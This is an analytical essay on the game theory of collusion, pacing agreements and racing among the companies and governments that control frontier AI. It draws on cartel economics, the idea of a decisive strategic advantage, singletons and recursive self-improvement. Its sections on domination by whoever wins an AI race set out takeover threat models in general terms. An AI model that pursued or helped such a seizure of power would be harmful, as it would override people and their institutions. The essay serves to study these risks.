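# Winner-take-all stakes, decisive strategic advantage and the stability of collusion among those who control AI

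## What would collusion among AI's controllers be, and what keeps it going?

Collusion is joint restraint among rivals, in which each competes less hard than it could on the understanding that the others will do the same. Economists know it best from markets where a few firms keep prices above the competitive level, but states also collude in this sense when they leave one another's territory alone. The word as used here does not imply that the restraint is illegal or harmful. Two airlines that fix their fares collude, and so would two developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that both slowed down to allow time for safety work. When the restraint lasts, the outcome is accommodation, a settled state in which rivals leave one another's position alone. Defection is breaking the restraint, whether by cutting prices, speeding up development or seizing power.

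A small number of companies and governments control the most capable AI systems. If they colluded, some writers think, a defector could gain lasting power over everybody else, rather than the temporarily higher profit that a defector gains in an ordinary market. These writers disagree about whether any restraint could survive such a large temptation.

### The rivals

The frontier companies, meaning the few developers whose models are the most capable at a given time (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), compete every day for largely the same customers. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, stand behind them. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a critique written at the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people had talked for years about an AI race between the two countries without making clear whether they meant a race for world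 domination or ordinary economic competition. The idea of a race for world domination became prominent only in 2024, largely through two essays, one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

States can race for domination without wanting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the standard account from international relations, in which each state guards its relative power for its own security because no authority stands above states and help from others is uncertain. A government that thinks AI will determine economic and military strength therefore has a reason to race, even if it would prefer that every state went more slowly.

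A state is not a single actor either, because its ministries, armed forces, ruling circle and the executives of the companies that run the systems may want different things. In the past, a faction could hardly use a national technology for itself. The researcher Katja Grace argued in an online reading group that the United States might have dominated the world with its atomic monopoly after 1945, but that any small group inside the country would have struggled to do so (KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*). AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove part of that difficulty.

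All these rivals are people and organisations. A separate literature studies collusion between AI systems, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) surveys ways to prevent it. The game theory overlaps because both kinds of collusion are easier for a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do.

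### What they could hold back on

Most obviously, companies that sell access to similar models could collude on price by each declining to undercut the others. They could also divide the market, as cartels do when they assign members territories or clients. The equivalent between states is a sphere of influence. Or they could limit the pace of development. Slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it, is called pacing, and heads of AI companies publicly called for it in 2026. Economists do not treat every such arrangement as a conspiracy. In *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*, a survey of research on cartels, Asker and Nocke (2021) count common technical standards among the kinds of cooperation that markets need, and they class coordination on investment or research as a harder case than price-fixing.

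The controllers might also collude over how little they concede to everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their populations largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. They trace mass schooling and wider political rights to that dependence, and think it also constrains autocrats, who cannot govern without some public acceptance. If machines did most of the work and their owners paid most of the tax, states would depend less on their populations. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and so has little need of its citizens' work. The comparison is looser than the paper suggests. The paper lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but this is true of neither, and their rulers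 have spent a good deal of oil money on keeping the public content.

A ruler who no longer needed the public could neglect it without colluding with anyone. But rivals for power sometimes try to win popular support by extending the vote or introducing a new pension, and they have less reason to do this once they stop competing with one another.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit collusion depends on an agreement, which requires communication. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, was fighting Braniff over routes out of Dallas. He told Braniff's chief executive, Howard Putnam, by phone: "Raise your goddam fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam recorded the call and gave the tape to the US Department of Justice. As Asker and Nocke point out, an invitation like this solves several problems at once. Both sides know which prices should move and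 by how much, and that the fight will continue if the answer is no.

In tacit collusion, rivals make no agreement. Each holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Economists still explain poorly how rivals reach such an understanding without talking, but Asker and Nocke describe a case where it happened over years, in the petrol market of Perth, Australia. In 2009 the BP chain began raising its prices on Wednesdays, and by mid-2010 the next-largest chain, Caltex, was following on Thursdays. BP then gradually moved its own increases to Thursday, and sometimes stopped leading to test whether the others would keep to the pattern. Eventually the market settled on a rise of two cents a litre every Thursday. A government website published each station's prices in advance so that drivers could shop around, and the stations apparently used it to watch each other.

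Statutes such as the US Sherman Act usually ban explicit collusion, but tacit collusion leaves no agreement to prosecute. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) reports that competition authorities have dealt with tacit collusion almost exclusively by controlling mergers.

The legal difference matters less to the stability of collusion than one might expect, because courts will not enforce an illegal price pact and cannot compel the United States and China to honour a treaty on AI. A government could enforce a lawful pacing agreement among companies on its own territory. In all other cases, restraint has to be self-enforcing, whether or not the parties have signed an agreement.

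### The incentive constraint

The threat of retaliation sustains collusion. In the simplest form of retaliation, if one party cheats, the others stop holding back and ordinary competition returns. Firms may also punish cheating more harshly, by fighting a temporary price war that pushes profits below the normal level or by targeting the cheat directly. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a single rival's vessels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), the report for the European Commission on which the later chapter draws, sets out two requirements for any of these punishments. The loss must outweigh the gain from cheating, and carrying out the punishment must be in the other firms' own interest once the cheating has happened.

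In one respect, AI companies could easily meet the second requirement, because a developer that sees a rival break a pause can resume its own training and would want to. Attacking the rival's data centres would hurt it far more, but a threat to do so would be harder to believe.

The gain from defecting comes now and the retaliation later, so an actor's choice depends a good deal on how much it values the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R and faces no risk, δ equals 1/(1 + R), so a yearly rate of 5 per cent gives a δ of about 0.95. A company about to run out of money, or a minister who expects to lose office next year, will have a much lower δ.

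The incentive constraint is the condition that keeping to the restraint is worth at least as much as defecting and facing the response. Let C be an actor's profit in each period of collusion, D its profit in the single period in which it defects before anybody responds, and N its profit in each period of the open competition that follows. D is larger than C, and C is larger than N. An actor that keeps to the restraint for ever receives

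C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

and an actor that defects receives D once and N from then on:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives the basic condition:

**δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)**

The top of the fraction is the extra profit from one period of cheating. The bottom is how far profit falls from that period to each later one. Collusion is easier to sustain when cheating adds little profit, or when open competition leaves everyone with low profits.

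Ivaldi and colleagues apply the condition to two firms that sell an identical product at the same cost. While they collude, they split the monopoly profit, π, and each earns π/2. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes every customer and earns all of π for one period. The price war that follows drives price down to cost and profit to zero. So D is π, C is π/2, N is 0, and the threshold is 1/2. If both firms value next period's profit at more than half of this period's, they can sustain even the full monopoly price.

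With n firms, each receives only π/n while the collusion lasts, but a firm that cheats still captures all of π. The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion becomes 1 − 1/n. Adding firms makes collusion harder to sustain because each firm has less to lose from a collapse and more customers to steal. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost.

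| Firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion | Highest interest rate per period | Longest delay before retaliation, at 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | about 14 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | about 8 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | about 4½ years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | about 2 years |

In the last column, a "period" is the detection lag, the time the others need to notice the cheating and respond. On these figures, two firms would keep colluding even if each could undercut the other unnoticed for a decade. No executive would rely on that result, because the example leaves out new entrants, swings in demand and all differences between the firms, and assumes that the same market will still exist in fourteen years.

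Differences between firms can make collusion harder to sustain, which matters for AI in particular because some developers are ahead of others. Suppose that two firms split the collusive profit unequally and the smaller one gets a share s. It will keep colluding only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s, so a firm with a tenth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, which usually reflect a deeper difference in cost or quality. That difference can also lead the stronger firm to defect, because a firm with lower costs or a better product gains more by undercutting its rivals and has less to fear from a price war with them.

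The price war is also an extreme case, since it destroys all profit. In another model, firms choose how much to produce, which is closer to AI companies deciding how much computing capacity to build. Asker and Nocke give an example with six identical firms. If the monopoly profit is 100, each firm earns 16.7 when all collude and 8.2 when all compete. A firm that expands its output while the other five hold back earns 34.0 for one period. The threshold is therefore 0.67, compared with 0.83 for six firms in the price war. Collusion is easier to keep because the much smaller gain from cheating outweighs the milder punishment.

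Getting all six firms to join is harder. If one stays out from the start and the other five collude, the five earn 8.9 each, barely more than under open competition, while the outsider earns 44.4, so every firm would like to be the outsider. A company or country that stayed out of a pacing agreement while the rest slowed down would be in much the same position.

The US government has bought vaccines in bulk partly to discourage collusion among suppliers, because a large order is more tempting to win and, when orders are infrequent, any punishment must wait until the next one. Retaliation also requires someone to notice the defection. Firms that cannot see one another's prices have to guess from their own sales, so they may mistake a slump in demand for cheating and start a price war. Parties can even disagree about what counts as cheating. In a 2007 chapter, Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether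 a Christmas promotion breaks the spirit of a tacit understanding on prices. The doubtful cases would be worse for an agreement on the pace of AI. A larger training run or the private use of an unreleased model might count as a breach, and both are harder for outsiders to observe than a price list.

An actor above the threshold can collude but may not. Repeated games of this kind have many possible outcomes, always including open competition, and the theory does not predict which one will occur. Asker and Nocke say bluntly that the theory is poor at predicting which industries form cartels. Prediction is harder still for AI because C, D and N include not only money but also security and political power, for which nobody has good numbers.

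### A prize that ends the game

The condition above assumes that the rivalry continues, so a defector gains for one period and then faces the same competitors, who are now hostile. That assumption may fail in a winner-take-all contest, where the first to succeed gets nearly all the value.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the largest prize of this sort a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects that is sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Winning a market requires much less, since a company could collect nearly all the revenue from AI and still answer to courts and tax inspectors. Mateusz argues from the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq that even great military superiority can be insufficient.

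Such an advantage might lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. Whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, and with good enough surveillance the resulting order might last indefinitely. The term is broader than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. A pact among AI's controllers could therefore become a singleton if its members policed one another and shut out every challenger.

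AI could produce so large a lead, when other technologies have not, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A developer that started this process slightly before its rivals might pull away from them. Whether it could pull far enough away depends on the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

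Some argue that this prize breaks the incentive constraint, because retaliation deters only those who will still have rivals capable of it, and a defector with a decisive strategic advantage would have none. Each controller must also worry that another will defect first. Ivaldi and colleagues note a weaker version of this in ordinary markets, where firms that expect a drastic innovation to drive some of them out are readier to cheat. Others answer that leads in AI are too small and too brief to offer anything permanent. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such speed he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The group was discussing a team with a billion-dollar budget, and Christiano remarked that even a ten-thousandfold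 rise in productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of the world's output. Frontier developers now spend vastly more than that, so a smaller jump would be enough, but they would still have to make it before the rest of the world, which is also improving, could respond.

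## When does a permanent prize make defection pay?

The size of a permanent prize can be irrelevant to whether collusion lasts, as it is in a model that Ivaldi and colleagues built to explain why innovation makes collusion on prices harder. The model takes their example of two identical firms and adds a chance ρ, in each later period, that one firm makes a drastic innovation and drives the other out of the market. The two firms are equally likely to be the innovator, which then holds a position worth V while its rival gets nothing.

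Until the innovation arrives, colluding firms earn π/2 each a period, half of the monopoly profit, as before. A firm that undercuts the other earns π once and then nothing from sales. It can still innovate, though. In every period it has the same chance of winning V, ρ/2, that it would have had by continuing to collude. Call the present value of all those chances X:

X = δ(ρ/2)V / (1 − δ(1 − ρ))

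Colluding is worth

(π/2) / (1 − δ(1 − ρ)) + X

and undercutting is worth π + X. Because X is in both, it drops out of the comparison and takes V with it, which leaves the condition

**δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − ρ))**

With no chance of innovation, the threshold is the familiar 1/2. It rises to 0.56 if ρ is 0.1 and to 0.67 if ρ is 0.25. Once ρ reaches 0.5, the threshold is at least 1, so the firms cannot collude, because a discount factor is always below 1.

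These figures would be the same whether V were the value of a good patent or of the whole world economy, because undercutting a rival on price doesn't change who innovates. Innovation makes collusion harder to sustain here because a firm that expects the market to end soon has less to lose from a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same threshold for a market in which an outsider innovates and drives out both firms, so that neither can win anything.

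The condition is fairly lenient for two patient firms. At a discount factor of 0.95, they could keep colluding until the chance of a drastic innovation passed 47 per cent a period. A period lasts only as long as a rival takes to respond. If that is a month, a breakthrough with even odds of arriving within a year has about a 6 per cent chance of arriving in any one period. The condition is stricter for larger groups. For n firms, the same algebra gives a minimum discount factor of (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance of a drastic innovation each period, so five firms could not collude once that chance reached 20 per cent, however patient they were.

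### Defection that improves the odds

A developer that cuts its prices may win customers without coming any closer to recursive self-improvement. If it breaks a pacing agreement, however, it gets a head start on everyone still keeping to it. The prize then no longer cancels out of the comparison between defecting and cooperating, because a developer that defects has a better chance of winning it than one that holds back.

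An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that restraint pays an actor 1 a period at a discount factor of 0.95, which makes it worth 20 in all. If restraint collapses and nobody wins, the open rivalry that follows is worth 8. Losing is worth 0. The defector wins a prize W with chance p, and its rival, which starts racing once it notices, wins with chance 0.1. To keep the sum simple, ignore the defector's extra profit in the first period. Defection is then worth pW + (0.9 − p) × 8, and it beats restraint when

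**p > 12.8 / (W − 8)**

If the winner simply adds its rival's share to its own, the prize is 40 and defection is worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds 0.40. The threshold falls to 0.18 with a prize of 80 and to 0.03 with a prize of 400. At the largest prize, an actor would give up a comfortable settlement even when it would very likely lose.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the prize is closer to 40 or to 400. Two companies that collude perfectly already collect the whole monopoly profit, so one that eliminates the other can at most double its income. For the prize to be much larger, the winner must take something that the colluding pair could not, for example from their customers or from countries that were never party to the agreement. Strategic preemption models of the AI race tend to assume a lopsided outcome from the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic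 Risk* (2025), for instance, includes a term for the share that the second mover keeps, which is expected to be close to zero.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give one of the few explicit estimates of the value of winning. They consider two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development and police the agreement with tamper-resistant security devices on AI chips. Restraint is worth 1 to each bloc and losing a race is worth 0. Ignoring the risk of a disaster that ruins both, a bloc gains by cheating when its chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning is more than 1. They estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, depending on how much each expected to hold under the agreement. It would be worth little more than 1 if states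 mostly wanted to keep what they had. They settle on an estimate of 1.5.

If winning were worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, a bloc would need a better than two-thirds chance of winning before it cheated. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at 74 per cent because they add a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Without that risk, the threshold falls to one half if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, and to one in ten if it is worth ten times as much. They acknowledge that the analysis is quite sensitive to this number, and they base 1.5 only on their judgement that it strikes a reasonable balance. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the race ends without a winner. This makes defection look worse than it should, because an actor that expects a failed bid to end in ordinary competition has less to fear from trying.

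Uncertainty about who would win can discourage a race when the prize is small, but not when it is large enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, although a confident front-runner may prefer to race, nobody can really know who will win, so even current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. This is right when the prize is 40. Restraint already gives each of the two rivals 20, and they cannot both expect more than that from a race unless at least one is overconfident. The argument fails when the prize is 400. If each had a 20 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise lost or fell back into open rivalry, each would expect about 85 from racing and only 20 from restraint, so each could prefer to race without believing it was the favourite.

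A clear front-runner is a problem even when the prize is small, but its rival may be able to dissuade it from racing by offering concessions. Suppose the prize is 40 and the leader would have a 0.6 chance of winning. Racing is worth 26.4 to the leader and 6.4 to the laggard. If the leader got 27 of the 40 from restraint and the laggard got 13, both would be better off than in a race. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions for a leading state that has no interest in an equal agreement. The leader would still have to trust the laggard to keep making them.

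The example also assumes that an actor who holds back will never win. But a developer with a strong lead may expect to win eventually under an orderly agreement, while rushing for the prize could provoke a rival into sabotage. When the prize is very large, each actor should care most about its total chance of winning, now or later, and for some that chance may be higher if they wait. So the low thresholds for a huge prize apply to actors who think they will never win if they hold back.

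### Defecting out of fear

An actor with no wish to dominate anyone may still defect because it thinks its rival is about to. In this example, the prize is still 40. A lone defector wins with probability 0.3 and its victim with probability 0.1, while if both race, each wins with probability 0.2. Whenever either races, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody wins and open rivalry follows, which is worth 8. A lone defector's expected payoff is therefore 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 8, or 16.8. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

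| Payoff to one actor | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 20 | 8.8 |
| It races | 16.8 | 12.8 |

If the rival holds back, the actor gets 20 by holding back too and 16.8 by racing, a difference of 3.2. If the rival races, an actor that holds back is left behind and gets 4 less than if it had raced. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the actor thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to race.

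A bigger prize quickly lowers that figure. With a prize of 45, an actor should race if it thinks its rival is more than 27 per cent likely to race, and with a prize of 50, the threshold is only 4 per cent. The actor would race against a rival it trusted completely only if the prize exceeded about 51. In a range below that, both sides sincerely prefer restraint, but a rumour could lead them to race.

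Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts but can each catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Economists use the term "strategic risk" for the doubt that ruins a stag hunt. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* models this risk as arising because players differ in how much they want to cooperate and can't see one another's preferences.

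In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use payoff tables of this sort to argue against the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first cut the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because such a race might cause catastrophes. Then they cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, because they doubt that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

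With their final numbers, however, the slightest suspicion that its rival will race is enough to make an actor race too. If the rival holds back, the actor now gets 3 whatever it does, but if the rival races, the actor gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint can survive doubt only if mutual restraint is worth more to the actor than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the actor could hold back as long as it thought its rival less than one-third likely to race.

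Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about beliefs is better. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such opponent exists. A country that races gives its opponent a reason to race too, and may persuade it that mutual restraint was never possible. They warn that belief in an AGI race could therefore be self-fulfilling. In the example above, a government that thought its rival 30 per cent likely to defect would do best to hold back. But if it started a crash programme as insurance and its rival found out, the rival could easily come to think the government more than 44 per cent likely to defect.

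A less terrible defeat would not necessarily make defection less tempting. Suppose the winner promised to leave the loser its territory and some of its income, so that losing was worth 5 instead of 0. If both sides believed the promise, the 44 per cent threshold would hardly move, because falling behind and losing a race would both be less frightening. Aarne and Petrie note something similar about their own model, which treats conquest by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. They think that states would prefer to be conquered by humans, and that allowing for this could make defection somewhat more tempting.

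### A defeated rival cannot retaliate

The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that AGI removes the repeated dealings that retaliation depends on. A country that overfishes will meet the other fishing nations again next season. It also depletes the stock that made overfishing profitable, whereas a lead in AI may grow with use. A country can absorb a nuclear first strike and still respond, but act65 sees no equivalent for a country whose rival reaches a controllable superintelligence first.

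Even if a permanent prize means that nobody could punish the winner, rivals may have months or years to respond after a defector breaks the agreement and before it wins. They can speed up their own work, cut off the defector's supplies or attack its data centres, and the sooner they notice the defection, the more effective these responses will be. Each response reduces the defector's chance of winning, and if that chance falls far enough, the responses deter defection just as a price war would.

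In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2016) changes the usual repeated game between competing firms in only one respect, by letting firms go bankrupt and leave the market for good. Each firm's financial strength is visible to everyone and drifts up and down over time. Any firm can start a price war, and the stronger it is compared with its rivals, the more likely it is to survive. Under certain conditions, including that no new firms can enter, very patient firms cannot collude in any equilibrium. They start fighting almost at once and continue until at most one is left.

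When there are only two firms, the stronger one has a better than even chance of winning a price war, so a peaceful division would have to give it more than half of the profit. But its strength will not last, and when the other firm becomes stronger, that firm will also demand more than half. There is not enough profit to satisfy both. The weaker firm would promise the stronger one a large share forever, but the stronger firm knows that its rival would break that promise once their positions were reversed, so it starts a price war while it still has the advantage. An AI leader would have the same reason to doubt a laggard that tried to buy it off, as in the example above. The laggard's best hope would be to hand over something it could not later take back.

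In the basic incentive constraint, a high discount factor helps sustain collusion. Here patience encourages defection, because a patient firm gives more weight to permanent monopoly profits relative to the temporary losses of a price war. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found the same reversal in a model of conflict, where the waste from fighting grew with the value that the parties put on the future. The waste also grew with the rate at which their resources could expand, which suggests that very fast growth from AI could make conflict more wasteful.

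The political scientist Tingley reaches a similar conclusion about bargaining between states. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, and the more its opponent values the future, the more reason that opponent has to fight now. According to an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell advocated a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, or the threat of one, to keep it from acquiring the atomic bomb. They reasoned along similar lines, but the United States did not follow their advice, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

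Firms have sometimes fought until a rival collapsed or sold out, when they might have colluded. Wiseman describes a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826, in which the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, eventually carried passengers for free and gave them dinner. Its rival, the Exchange Line, had far fewer resources and collapsed. Around 1900 Southern Bell Telephone turned down a competitor in Lynchburg, Virginia, that proposed to raise rates and stop poaching subscribers. After five years of heavy losses in Richmond, it bought out its rival there for a third of the original asking price.

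Unequal patience may be as dangerous to collusion as patience on both sides. In *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion*, Coloma finds that a firm preys on its rival when it values the future highly and the rival does not. When both are patient, collusion is possible, but so is a war of attrition. An AI company with a rich parent could be in a position to prey on a competitor that had to raise new money every year.

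Most markets with a few large firms do not end like this, and Wiseman's conditions help to explain why. For collusion to be impossible, the survivor of a price war must be able to take over most of what the rivals earned together. If two rivals together earn 1.5 times what a lone survivor would, collusion is impossible only if a firm has a better than 75 per cent chance of winning at its strongest moment. If they earn twice as much, because each serves customers the other cannot reach profitably, no chance of winning is high enough. Two AI powers might be close to that case if they have separate home markets and their governments refuse to buy from each other.

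The defector must also be able to eliminate its rival. Members of the American railroad cartel of the 1880s could not, because courts relieved bankrupt lines of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to get more business. A government might likewise keep a failing national AI company running. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) find that when one of two firms with limited finances can bankrupt the other, the usual threat of returning to competition may no longer sustain collusion. Collusion can still survive under an arrangement in which neither firm could bankrupt the other without going bankrupt itself.

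New entrants usually undermine a cartel, but in Wiseman's model they can make one possible. An outsider might risk a price war against a single firm but would be much less willing to fight several firms acting together, so each incumbent benefits from keeping the others in business. Quartz's *Even competition is bad for consumers* illustrates a similar model with the taxi apps Uber and Lyft. If a powerful newcomer were waiting to replace Lyft, Uber would compete less aggressively when Lyft got into trouble, to help it survive. Without that threat, any sign of weakness in Lyft could set off a price war. Frontier developers may likewise prefer a familiar rival to whoever would replace it, unless they think that victory would let them shut out newcomers as well.

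### Known and uncertain endings

Suppose every actor knew that the contest for AI would end in ten years. In the tenth year, nobody could punish cheating later, so every actor would defect. Knowing this, they would also defect in the ninth year, because holding back then could not secure restraint in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so they would defect from the start. Game Theory 101's *Perhaps repeated interactions can solve the prisoner's dilemma…*, a lesson about conflict between states, concludes that repeated dealings can solve the dilemma only if the states do not know when those dealings will end.

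An uncertain ending need not have this effect, because the firms have no known last round to reason backwards from. The drastic-innovation model already has such an ending. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10 per cent chance each period that the game will end, the firms behave as if their discount factor were 0.855, well above the 0.5 that two firms need to sustain collusion. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* tested the difference in a laboratory by comparing games that might stop at random after any round with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, by roughly as much as the theory predicts.

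Nobody knows when, or whether, a decisive lead in AI will become possible. This uncertainty helps sustain restraint, but less than it may appear to. Suppose everyone expected the chance of a drastic breakthrough to stay low for five years, then rise above 47 per cent a period and stay there. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.95 could not collude after the rise. They would therefore have no future collusion to protect in the period just before it, so restraint would fail then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, even though nobody knows the date of the breakthrough. For restraint to last, the actors must also be unsure, or disagree, about when the chance will rise.

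The unravelling argument assumes that everyone reasons it through and trusts the others to do the same, but learning programs do not reason this way. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) studies pricing programs that sell a limited stock within a fixed period. Undercutting is profitable in a single round because no punishment can follow, yet the programs in its experiments showed signs of collusion. People, too, may keep a bargain longer than backward reasoning would suggest. With a permanent prize at the end, though, an actor that trusted its rival one round too long would have no later round in which to learn from the mistake.

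### Is the prize unlimited?

Some people in the industry describe the prize as though it had no upper limit. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.) Altman added that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have this. The same piece rejects a projection valuing OpenAI at $30.9 trillion as a basis for pricing the company. Even that sum is less than the world's annual output.

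If the prize were infinite, any chance of winning it would justify defection. But the incentive constraint depends on how much the people choosing value each outcome, and people who already have a great deal usually value further gains less. A second billion changes a person's life less than the first did. This also makes people averse to risk, because in a fair bet to double their wealth, what they could win is worth less to them than what they could lose.

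To get a rough idea of the effect, we can suppose that an actor values resources in proportion to their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. The other payoffs in the example stay the same.

| Resources won, compared with restraint | Chance of winning needed, if value rises in proportion | Chance needed, if value rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.40 | 0.63 |
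| 4 times | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 20 times | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The required chance of success falls back to 0.03 only if the winner gains 400 times what restraint gave it. And if resources beyond some level add no value, an actor who is well enough off under restraint will not defect even for the whole light cone. When complete victory is worth at most twice as much as restraint, the defector in the example needs a chance above 0.40, however many galaxies it stands to gain.

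Diminishing value restrains comfortable actors much more than desperate ones. If restraint were worth only 10 to a struggling company or a state that felt its position slipping, a 9 per cent chance of winning a prize of 40 would be enough to make it defect. Such an actor might accept terrible odds because it had so little to lose. An agreement that froze the present ranking would put some of those at the bottom in this position.

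The argument also works poorly for people who value rank above wealth, because an agreement among equals leaves no one in first place, however rich it makes them. If losing was worth nothing and a race always produced a winner, a leader who valued sole control five times as highly as a shared position would find a one-in-five chance of winning worth as much as sharing. A larger share of the profits would do little to change that. As act65 points out, the belief that the prize is absolute can have this effect even if it is wrong, as long as the people who decide hold it.

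Altman has described such a motive. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he wrote that AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it" and that it "makes people do crazy things". The ring is from Tolkien's novels, where its wearers use it to dominate others. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, Altman meant the idea of being the one who controls AGI.

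The best-documented case is a 2017 quarrel among OpenAI's founders over who should run the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiations had shown "absolute control is extremely important to you". They feared a structure that could give him that control. The email, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes from court filings, is evidence of what two people negotiating against him thought of him, and Musk had described his aims differently. However, it predates his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI, a party to that suit, says Musk left when he did not get majority equity and full control. His co-founders had prevented him from taking sole control of the company, and in 2023 he started xAI to compete with it.

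## Could a small lead grow into lasting dominance?

A developer that wants sole control of AI might gain only a few months on its rivals by breaking a pacing agreement. To gain permanent control, it would have to turn that lead in time into a large lead in capability, then use that capability to overpower everyone else before they caught up. Dario Amodei has argued that AI makes this possible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a 2025 passage in which he wrote that AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

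### From months to multiples

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the technology improves. If capability doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

**2^(L/d)**

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead has a system that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. If the leader's system can finish a job that takes a skilled person 17 hours, the rival's can finish one that takes ten.

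| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Week | about 20 times | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

Nobody has observed the faster rates, which come from scenarios in which AI does all the research on AI. In those scenarios, "capability" means how much mental work a fixed stock of chips can do, not task length. A leader with 8,000 times its rival's capacity could run 8,000 automated researchers for each of its rival's, but it would not make discoveries 8,000 times as fast, because many of those researchers would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment.

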